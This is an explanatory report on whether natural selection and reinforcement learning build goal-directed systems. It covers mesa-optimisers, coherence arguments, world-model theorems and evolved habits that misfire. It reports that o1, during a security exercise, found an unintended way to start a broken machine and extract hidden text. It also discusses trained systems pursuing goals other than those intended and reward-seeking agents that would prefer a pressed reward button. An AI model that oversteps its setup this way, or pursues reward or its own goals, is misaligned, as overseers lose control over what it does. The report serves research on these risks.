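# Do evolution and reinforcement learning reliably produce goal-directed systems, and why does optimisation stay imperfect?

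## What it means for a training process to produce a goal-directed system

Evolution by natural selection and reinforcement learning, a way of training artificial systems by trial and error, both keep whatever performs well. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such processes tend to build systems that pursue goals. To see what is in dispute, suppose that engineers train two robots in the same building and reward each for reaching a charger. One learns to turn left, then right. The other learns to locate the charger and drive to it. As long as the charger stays put, both robots reach it every time and get identical scores. If somebody moves the charger into the next room, the first robot still turns left, then right, and stops at a bare wall, while the second still reaches the charger.

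Training gave both robots full marks, yet only one of them has anything that deserves the name of a goal.

### Two optimisation processes

An optimisation process repeatedly changes a system in ways that raise some measure of performance. In evolution by natural selection, the measure is fitness, or expected reproductive success. Individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and variants that lead to more offspring become more common. Nobody plans this, and it changes the make-up of a population rather than any single organism.

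Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a standard way of writing such a change:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of a trait, θ̄ its average over the population, and w the relative fitness of each type, scaled so that the average is 1. The covariance measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. The last term covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. For example, half the beetles in a population might have long legs (θ = 1) and a relative fitness of 1.1, while the other half have short legs (θ = 0) and a relative fitness of 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so if offspring inherit leg length unchanged, the share of long-legged beetles rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation.

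Reinforcement learning works on a policy, the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. The policy is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to change the policy. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of update rules whose simplest member is

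Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

This time θ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size, and r is the reward. The expression π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, measures how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise the log-probability of the action just taken. A positive reward therefore makes that action more likely next time.

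Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. For a left turn, the gradient of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p. If the robot starts at p = 0.5, turns left and receives a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p rises from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. After thousands of such steps, the robot habitually turns left. If the reward is zero, this simplest rule leaves θ unchanged. Williams gives a more general rule that replaces the reward r with r − b, where b is a baseline. If b is an estimate of the coming reward based on past experience, a reward below b makes the action less likely. Williams notes a general belief that this kind of comparison improves performance.

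Rewards often come late. The version of the rule for longer tasks multiplies a single reward at the end of a run by the summed gradients of all the actions in it, so a pointless detour on the way to the charger gets the same credit as the turn that mattered. These errors in credit average out only over many runs. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives much the same rule but discounts later rewards. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to language models, where the reward r combines a score from a reward model (a second network that grades answers) with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

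Frank shows that as the variation in a population narrows around its average, the covariance term becomes a step along a gradient, and natural selection and gradient-based learning become cases of one mathematical form. This form is a way of dividing any such change into parts, and Frank is explicit that it is not an empirical hypothesis. It justifies calling both optimisation processes, but it does not establish whether they build similar things.

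Williams proved that the average update lies in a direction that increases expected reward and that, with positive learning rates, it is zero only where the slope of expected reward is zero. Because this result describes only the slope under the current policy, it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the policy with the highest expected reward.

Suppose the engineers now move the charger on one day in ten. The robot that locates the charger still succeeds every day, so its policy is a global optimum, meaning that no other policy scores higher. The robot with the routine succeeds on nine days out of ten and may well be stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. A slightly stronger tendency to turn right at the junction would reduce its reward on most days, and recognising a charger would help little until it can steer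 by what it sees. A search may also end sooner, at the first solution that is good enough, which is known as satisficing. If the charger never moves, however, both policies are global optima, so even perfect optimisation would not favour the robot with the goal.

### Goals in behaviour and goals in mechanism

"Goal-directed" can describe what a system does or how it works inside. This report uses the behavioural definition unless the mechanism is at issue. By that definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it tends to bring about a certain outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. The definition comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, and Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains his two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the outcome by different paths or from different initial positions.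 It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that threaten to prevent the outcome. Bedau's example is a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, bringing the concentration back to that level.

A marble in a bowl also passes this test, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another in a suitable sense. Bedau considers five versions of this requirement and argues that each either counts some elaborate pendulum or marble as goal-directed or excludes the kidneys. He thinks no purely descriptive account can work, because the notion of a goal involves value.

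The marble is perhaps a smaller problem than it looks when comparing two robots, because one can name an outcome and a range of disturbances and ask which robot still brings the outcome about. A more serious problem is that behaviour seldom settles which outcome is the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal could be this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. If there is no cheese in the maze, random wandering looks the same as a search for it. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that numerical measures of it only express how well a formal model fits the system. That conclusion seems too strong for the charger example, where moving one object distinguishes between the possible goals. But a claim about a system's goal is incomplete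 until someone states which alternatives the test ruled out.

Under the mechanistic definition, a system has a goal if it internally represents outcomes, consciously or not, and chooses actions to bring them about. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes one way this can work. The system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with how things actually are, and then acts to change them.

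Psychologists have a test to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and the experimenters then use conditioning to make that food unattractive. Okasha reports the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criterion, under which the behaviour is habitual if the rat keeps pressing. If the pressing depends on whether the rat still wants the food, it meets this criterion for a goal-directed action. Dickinson also requires that the animal be sensitive to the causal link between action and outcome, which Okasha finds too strict.

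A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. *Portia* spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they appear to scan the ground beforehand as if planning a route. According to Okasha, who draws on the psychologist Louise Barrett, they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which happens to lead them along the most direct route. On this account, their behaviour is plastic but involves no plan. Conversely, people who have a goal clearly in mind sometimes change it or give up, and so fail the test of persistence.

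### Whether organisms literally have goals

Biologists do not readily accept that evolution has given organisms goals, so we cannot treat organisms as a settled case and ask only whether training also produces systems with goals.

Mid-century authors such as Nagel and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr assumed that goal-directedness was an objective property and argued about its definition. Okasha doubts this. A tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a limb and a salmon finding its natal stream all reach an endpoint reliably, but explaining one of these processes doesn't help explain the others. People also have a well-documented tendency to see purpose where there is none, and that may be the only reason we group these processes together. Okasha concludes that the assumption is defensible only if the processes share some feature of their internal mechanisms, and considers a representation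 of the goal the most promising candidate.

Animals with nervous systems are a better case. Scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching and choose places out of their view, and some researchers argue that only beliefs and desires can explain this. Okasha tentatively accepts that some animals have goals in this sense, because their brains have so much in common with human brains. But when honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, a biologist may write that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. On Okasha's view, the bees have no such desire, and the biologist is describing the behaviour's evolutionary function in the language of motives.

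Such talk is still useful, because most traits of an organism contribute to the same end, its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and it can fail. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, though the rest of its behaviour still serves the ant. A sheep is more likely to eat the ant there, which lets the fluke complete its life cycle.

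DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that there is no need to credit all organisms with a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity beyond their mechanisms and their history of selection. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco adds that the claim that organisms devise their own goals can be tested only in subjects that can report their mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies in the same article that agency, as she uses the term, does not involve conscious desire or intention, and that its presence across life is a testable hypothesis. Levin and Resnik (2026) go further in *Mind Everywhere* and defend a notion of goal-directedness that covers both evolved and engineered systems. They want to judge this notion by experiments and by the new capabilities it helps to discover.

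Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose testing whether an entity can maintain itself and reproduce after being moved at random within its normal environment. Bacteria and most other whole organisms can, but a single human gene cannot. An entity that passes is only a candidate for having goals. The test is meant for living things, so a robot's failure to reproduce would not show whether it has goals.

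An argument from evolution to AI can therefore rely firmly only on humans and, more tentatively, on some other animals. For other organisms, we can say that selection produced behaviour that reliably reaches certain outcomes, but whether it also produced goals in the mechanistic sense has to be shown species by species.

### Selected for, and pursued

A system's goal may differ from what the optimisation process selected it for. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, since experimenters can steer it with artificial lamps. But selection favoured the movement for a different advantage that goes along with light, which Okasha suggests is avoiding predators. Keeping the light constant secures that advantage in the plankton's ordinary surroundings, but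 might not do so under a lamp.

The usual descriptions of reinforcement learning tend to hide this distinction. Williams states that "the objective of the reinforcement learning system" is to find the weights with the highest expected reward. This is correct as a description of the training procedure, but it does not follow that the finished network has the same objective, or any objective. In the update rule, r only scales the change in the parameters, and the rule does not require the policy to represent reward or chargers.

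We need to ask separately whether a robot pursues any goal, which goal it pursues, and how completely it pursues it. Moving the charger is a fair test of the first question. On the second, the robot that found the charger in the next room may have been heading for the charger's status light, in which case it will follow a similar light into a cupboard. A robot might also pursue its goal incompletely, for example by looking for the charger in every room but giving up at the first closed door.

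There are three competing views of what optimisation produces, though they are not strictly exclusive. The first is that optimisation pressure favours goal-directed systems, because a system that works towards an outcome keeps succeeding where a fixed routine fails. The second is that selection produces habits and drives that suited past conditions, rather than a pursuit of whatever it selected for. The third is that goal-directedness stays partial even where more of it would help, because there are limits to both the search for better designs and the substrate, the material in which a system is realised (such as neurons or an artificial network).

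## The view that optimisation pressure favours goal-directed systems

Defenders of this view think that circumstances in most demanding tasks vary too much for a fixed routine to work, as when finding a charger that somebody keeps moving. Some arguments for the view are about whether training produces goals at all, while others only concern how a system behaves once it has them.

### Why training might find a search procedure

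*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimiser, and it may sometimes produce a network that is also an optimiser. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and calls the training process the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser has a goal in the mechanistic sense, so the argument is for more than plastic and persistent behaviour.

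The argument starts from the premise that reliable success takes a certain amount of selection among possible policies or actions, measured in bits. Each bit halves the options that remain. Training can make this selection in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can make it when it acts by searching for an action that suits the situation.

Suppose a robot must pass k junctions to reach its charger. Each junction has two passages, one of which is a dead end. Engineers change the dead ends overnight, so there are 2^k possible layouts, and the robot receives a floor plan each morning. A robot that works from a table needs an entry for every layout, which means 8 entries for three junctions and 1,073,741,824 for thirty. A robot that searches can try a passage on the plan, back up if it is a dead end and take the other. With thirty junctions it checks at most sixty passages,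 and its instructions hardly get longer because the same few steps apply at each junction. A million days of training, each with a new layout, would fill in less than a thousandth of the thirty-junction table, and the robot would have nothing to go on for the remaining layouts.

Hubinger and colleagues express this saving in training effort with a small model:

x* = arg max over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

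N is the number of situations in the environment, and P is the total number of bits of selection that training can supply. The learned system supplies another x bits in each situation by searching, and training needs f(x) bits to build a system that can do this. Training must divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among all N situations to tune the system's responses, while the x bits from search are available in full in each one. The model assumes that training settles on the x that gives the most total bits per situation.

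If f is smooth, the best x is where f′(x) = N. Search is worth adding until one more bit of it would take N bits of training. Suppose f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With two situations, the best x is 1, and tuning supplies nearly 5,000 bits in each, so search hardly matters. With a hundred situations, the best x is 50, and tuning adds only 75 bits in each. With two hundred, building the search uses all 10,000 bits of training.

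Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They assume, for example, that the optimisation needed to build a search procedure hardly depends on N, because search is a general method. The weakest assumption is probably that each situation requires a distinct policy. If the robot could see from every junction which passage was blocked, the rule "take the open one" would cover all billion layouts without a table or a search. So the argument strongly favours search over tables, but its case for search over compact rules of thumb is much weaker. How often an environment allows such rules is an empirical question, which biologists have studied with evolutionary models.

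A second reason to expect search is that training tends to favour simple solutions. Programmers sometimes penalise complexity, and neural networks seem to favour simple functions even without a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment that contains a single long and complicated maze. A list of all the turns would be long, whereas a general program for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. A process that favours short descriptions might therefore find the general program, even though it was tested on only one maze.

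When the charger never moves and both robots earn the same reward, a bias towards simplicity could determine which one optimisation produces. If the route has only two turns, the bias would presumably favour the routine, since "left, then right" is shorter than any search procedure. It would favour search only when the route is long.

The pressure for compactness may be stronger in evolution than in current machine learning. A genome specifies a brain only indirectly, so a limited amount of DNA has to produce a great deal of structure. Deep learning has no such bottleneck because it adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution to illustrate the argument from variety. Plants rely on fairly simple responses that evolution tuned in advance, while humans can work out what to do in circumstances that no ancestor met, and have gone on to build computers.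 They offer this as an analogy and, to some extent, a proof of possibility, but don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

They also discuss what works against mesa-optimisers. The most serious obstacle is that training proceeds by small improvements. A search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place, in which case training can get stuck at a local optimum before reaching it. Limits on running time also discourage search, because using a ready-made response is faster than working one out. Some tasks are too simple to need search, such as tic-tac-toe, where a few rules are enough for perfect play. Developers could deliberately keep tasks narrow by training many specialised systems instead of a general one. They could also write the search procedure themselves, as they did for the best chess and Go programs of the time, which leaves the network less to gain from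 learning its own. A model that learns a separate output for every input cannot become a mesa-optimiser, however long it trains.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that conditions still favoured finely tuned heuristics over search for many models, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. They expected search to become more likely in systems that can store intermediate results and refer back to them. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering now do this, and they use far more computation at run time, so two of the obstacles to search have become smaller.

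Even if training does find a search procedure, it doesn't follow that the system has coherent objectives. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have them, but they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### What the training regime selects for

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers this definition promising but incomplete. It is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents, and the definition makes no distinction between human planners and gradient descent, which only ever looks for the next small improvement. Ngo instead breaks goal-directed agency down into six abilities:

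- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it
- planning, or considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or judging these plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or being sensitive to effects that are distant in space and time
- coherence, or being internally unified behind the plan one judges best
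- flexibility, or adapting the plan when circumstances change

A system can have a lot of one of these abilities and little of another. A satnav is somewhat consequentialist, since it sends drivers around congestion, but it has hardly any of the other abilities. Humans have all six, though we are less coherent when we are undecided about something.

Ngo argues that these abilities develop when training selects for them, not simply because a system becomes more intelligent. He supports this with Moravec's paradox, which says that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. It may therefore be easier to build a system that does scientific research than one with anything like human desires. The human visual system does very sophisticated processing but isn't particularly goal-directed. Similarly, Ngo can imagine language models that acquire none of the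 six abilities but learn to answer questions no human can.

Other training regimes would favour goal-directed systems more strongly. In an open-ended environment, agents that think strategically about the distant effects of their actions will generally do better. Competition strengthens this pressure because opponents will disrupt inflexible plans. However, the effect of many agents interacting is hard to predict, and among humans it also led to altruistic behaviour, which is not always aimed at consequences. Ngo expects economic pressure to favour goal-directed systems too, since the most useful systems will be those that can work out how to achieve an assigned goal in ways nobody trained them for.

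If Ngo is right, certain kinds of task favour goal-directed systems, rather than optimisation pressure in general. The first view is then more plausible for the language models that companies now train by reinforcement learning on long tasks than for earlier ones that learned only to predict text. The case is also stronger for some of the six abilities than for others. Long tasks directly reward planning and flexibility, but no training task lasts for decades, so concern for the very long term would have to arise by generalisation. Ngo thinks this is likely, because some people try to influence the world centuries from now even though evolution never selected for that.

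### Persistence on hard tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasise the difficulty of the task. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask what it would take for an AI to cure various diseases. Alzheimer's disease might be curable with a simple drug that a system with good medical intuitions could pick out. Cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology. They think that to cure ageing, a system would have to decide what it needs to know, devise experiments to find out, and carry on when these fail.

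The argument can be stated using reinforcement learning's update rule, which makes the actions in rewarded runs more likely. On a hard task, most rewarded runs are ones in which the system met an obstacle and found a way past it. The obstacles differ from task to task, so these runs share the pattern of noticing a failure and trying something else more than they share any particular action. Training on many hard tasks should therefore strengthen this pattern, even if nobody rewards persistence as such.

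Yudkowsky and Soares see the beginnings of this in o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason through problems before answering. During a security exercise, o1 had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault kept the machine from starting. The model found a way to start the machine and make it output the text. They stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The case is good evidence that persistence carries over to new tasks, but weaker evidence that the model has goals of its own, because the exercise specified what to retrieve.

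They make a similar argument about evolution. Prehistoric humans who kept trying to get a hot meal, a sharper axe or an attractive mate left more descendants than those who sat idle, and they didn't need to want descendants to do so. Drives can help a creature succeed by a standard it isn't pursuing, at least until it is clever enough to invent something like birth control, which lets it satisfy its sexual drive without reproducing.

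Soares had already separated the two claims in an earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. The first is that a system that achieves a distant goal despite obstacles behaves, seen from the outside, as if it wants something. The second is that the system need not want what it was trained to achieve. The first claim is close to true by definition, since goal-directed behaviour here means reaching an outcome despite obstacles. The dispute is over how far such behaviour extends. A system might persistently pursue whatever task a user sets it and have no aim between tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a mind could reshape the world as humanity has without some tenacity, but a system that is tenacious only when given a task would also meet this condition.

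### Money pumps and coherence

Another argument for the first view comes from decision theory. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the exchange. Starting with an apple, the trader pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. The trader now has the same apple but is three pennies poorer, and the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, can repeat.

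The remedy is to rank the options consistently. When the outcomes are uncertain, proponents of the argument go further and recommend maximising expected utility. An agent that does this gives each possible outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and chooses the option with the highest value of

EU = Σ p(x) u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the outcome under that option. The full coherence argument then runs as follows. Agents that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse for them by their own lights. Sufficiently advanced agents will not do this, so they will look like expected utility maximisers. And an expected utility maximiser pursues goals.

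The AI researcher Rohin Shah denies the last step. Take any system whatever, such as a robot that does nothing but twitch, and define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

By this standard the twitching robot maximises utility perfectly. Every possible behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so describing a system this way does not tell us that it is goal-directed. The trader in the example could also be rational, and simply like passing fruit around in a circle. To exclude such cases we would have to assume that the system cares about states of the world and not about entire histories, and the theorems don't include that assumption.

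The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results usually cited for that step and finds that none of them establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not mention money pumps or losses. Other results do concern losses, but they either constrain only the agent's beliefs or assume some of the axioms.

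One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If this person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. It may well not, in which case the two options are not comparable for this person.

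There is a money pump against such people too. Somebody who could have the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose the dollar. But they don't have to make the second swap. Thornley points out that they can prevent the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent that can foresee the trades on offer, and whose strict preferences contain no cycles, can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference. It will then avoid every money pump of this kind, though we still cannot represent it as maximising expected utility.

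One commenter on the essay replied that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible routes to the same conclusion. But the burden of proof seems to fall on defenders of the coherence argument, since it makes a claim about all sufficiently advanced agents. Other critics object that Thornley defines a coherence theorem too narrowly. They would include any result of the form "if you avoid defeating your own purposes in this way, we can view you as having that kind of consistency". Such results exist, but they show less than the original argument was supposed to show.

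Grace (2021) gives the best answer to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that coherence does not logically exclude any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no more useful than the $5 one. An outside observer could always invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the assistant in fact prefers more money to less, and only weights this preference differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change.

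Grace describes three ways the pressure can act. The agent may revise its own preferences, its designers or the selection process may revise them, or more coherent competitors may outcompete it. Grace expects the result to resemble the original system with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to start seeking elaborate sequences of trades. It will also pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer wastes effort working against itself.

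Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans still make choices that violate expected utility theory, even after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She also notes that the argument does not obviously apply to a system that starts with nothing like preferences. The argument is therefore mainly about how completely a system pursues its goals, and only slightly about whether it acquires any.

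Some defenders appeal directly to training instead of the theorems. Reinforcement learning typically scores later outcomes, so a policy that spends resources only to end up where it started earns less reward, and training will remove it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that training scores outcomes. As the robot with the fixed routine illustrates, a system can also score well on outcomes without representing any of them.

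### What competence at many goals requires

A system that chooses actions by their outcomes needs some way to predict those outcomes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their theorem assumes only that the agent succeeds at some minimum rate. Unlike the coherence argument, it places no conditions on the agent's preferences.

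They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions to choose from, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. Somebody else supplies the goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals ("reach the door, then the charger") or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

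A world model, in this setting, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that anyone who knows the agent's policy can derive an estimate P̂ from it with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, an optimal agent (δ = 0) at a depth of 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success, the error bound rises to about 0.14. At a depth of 5,001, the error bound for an optimal agent falls to 0.01.

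The proof gives the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on some fraction of the robot's pushes. With its first move, the robot bets that the door will open either at most k times in the next hundred pushes or more than k times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, so it bets on more than k openings when k is low and on at most k when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, the door must open on roughly 70 per cent of pushes. A robot whose policy contained no information about the door could not choose well for every k.

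Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only partly. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

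This result depends on the tasks taking several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent aims only at the immediate result of its next action, even an optimal policy need not contain any information about these probabilities. This fits Ngo's claim that the training regime matters, since short-horizon tasks do not force a system to learn what it would need for planning.

However, the theorem is seriously limited as support for the first view, because it assumes competence at many goals and does not explain why training would produce it. It also does not imply that the agent has any goal of its own, since each goal is given to it as an input. Richens and colleagues make clear that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem holds for any architecture, so it would apply even to an astronomically large table that listed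 the right action for every history and every goal. To conclude that a system plans with its encoded model, we still need Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training cannot fill in a table that large and will have to find something more compact.

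## The view that selection leaves habits and drives, not a pursuit of what was selected for

Pressure towards compact solutions can produce a planner, but it can also produce a few simple rules that work only in the conditions where selection took place. Evolutionary psychologists argued this about animals and humans, and some AI researchers have since argued something similar about reinforcement learning.

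### Adaptation-executers

An organism receives its genes at conception, before it meets any of the conditions it will live in. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) conclude from this that present conditions explain nothing about an organism's design. Past selection built its mechanisms, which produce adaptive behaviour today only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. Tooby and Cosmides came to call organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers.

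To explain why a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will instead ask how the salt helps her reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides's explanation would be the same even if the salt does nothing for her reproduction today, or harms it.

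This view leaves room for goals. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms represent a state of the world and regulate behaviour until that state comes about. These goals include staying warm and protecting an infant, but they are confident that no human mechanism represents fitness as its goal, and doubt that any computational system could. They think people mistakenly credit organisms with "evolution's goal" because evolution involves feedback, which looks a little like goal-seeking. Even a conscious planner has to sort each new situation into categories that selection shaped in ancestral environments.

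One critic objected that this is like saying that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, executes instructions and so does not maximise its chances in the game. Executing instructions is how a chess program maximises anything. The critic is right that both descriptions can be true, but when conditions change, behaviour that used to serve a goal may no longer do so. A chess program in a position nobody has ever played still looks for a win, whereas the taste for salt persists in places where salt is cheap and most people eat too much of it. Some evolutionary biologists nevertheless take it as their null hypothesis that people behave as if inclusive fitness were their ultimate goal. Inclusive fitness counts the reproduction of relatives, who tend to share one's genes, as well as one's own. These biologists mean that evolution shaped what people find pleasant and unpleasant, not that anyone consciously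 aims at inclusive fitness.

### The moth and the lamp

The usual illustration of an adaptation that misfires is the moth that flies into a candle. Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, credits the analogy to the zoologist R. D. Alexander. Many insects steer by the sun, moon or stars, which are so far away that their rays arrive parallel. An insect that keeps these rays at a constant angle to its course flies in a straight line. The rays of a candle spread out from a point, so the same rule produces a spiral. If the moth keeps the candle at an angle α to its course, its distance from the flame is

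r = r₀ × e^(−φ cot α)

where r₀ is the starting distance and φ is how far round the candle the moth has flown, in radians. At an angle of 80°, each full circuit leaves it at about a third of its previous distance. At 30°, it covers more than nine tenths of the distance in the first quarter-turn. At exactly 90° it circles for ever, and at wider angles it spirals away.

Dawkins thinks the puzzle comes partly from how we describe the behaviour. If we ask why moths fly into candles, we look for a benefit and find none. But there is a good reason for them to hold a fixed angle to light rays, and the burnt moths are a by-product of that rule. Selection might not correct the rule even given time to catch up. Telling candles from stars has drawbacks of its own, and moths that do it might fare worse on average than moths that run a small risk of burning.

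Dawkins offered the compass only as a hypothesis, and it now looks wrong for insects close to a lamp. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects of ten orders around lamps in Costa Rica and tracked dragonflies and moths in a laboratory with motion capture. The insects flew at right angles to the light with their backs tilted towards it, and seldom flew straight at it. On an index from −1 (back tilted away from the light) to 1 (back tilted towards it), the four main species scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while one of the dragonfly species scored 0.17 in the dark.

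The rule appears to be "keep your back to the brightest side". Throughout the history of insect flight, the brightest side has been the sky, even at night, so the rule keeps an insect the right way up. Beside a lamp, an insect following the rule tilts its back towards the bulb and circles it. An insect flying away from the lamp climbs steeply until it stalls, and one passing over it turns upside down and dives.

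Fabian and colleagues tested this against the compass hypothesis by switching between two lamps while insects were circling one of them. An insect that mistakes a lamp for the moon should keep it on the same side of its body. In 37 trials the insect went on to circle the second lamp, and in 25 of these it reversed direction, which put the light on its other side. The researchers also stretched a white sheet overhead and lit it from below, like a sky. Insects flew normally under it, but when the lit sheet lay on the ground, they flipped over and crashed. A simulated insect with the back-tilting rule reproduced the circling, the stalls and the dives, while one that used the light as a compass did not fly at the same steady right angle to it.

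In Science News Explores' *Which way is up?*, the biologist Florian Altermatt, who took no part in the study, calls this the first "satisfying answer". The explanation doesn't cover every case. Oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies flew over the lamps undisturbed, nobody knows why insects do not tilt towards the moon, and Fabian and colleagues did not test what brings insects to a lamp from far away. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) reports that about a third of the males of one moth species flew directly towards a lamp, while none of 30 egg-laying females responded. Artificial light may also disrupt navigation without attracting insects. In *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025), moths that should have headed south in autumn headed north-east, towards the darkest part of a light-polluted sky.

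The argument still holds with the corrected rule. In Michigan Public's *'Like moths to a flame'?* (2024), Fabian remarks that the rule "works beautifully until somebody invents the lamp". But the correction does affect how we should classify the moth. An insect that keeps turning its back to the light from many different positions is goal-directed by the behavioural definition, and the outcome it brings about is having its back to the light. So selection did produce a small amount of goal-directedness in the moth, aimed at something that used to go along with flying upright.

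### Reward as reinforcement

The AI researcher Alex Turner makes the corresponding claim about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that get a lot of reward and reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather have someone press its reward button than put rubbish in the bin without reward.

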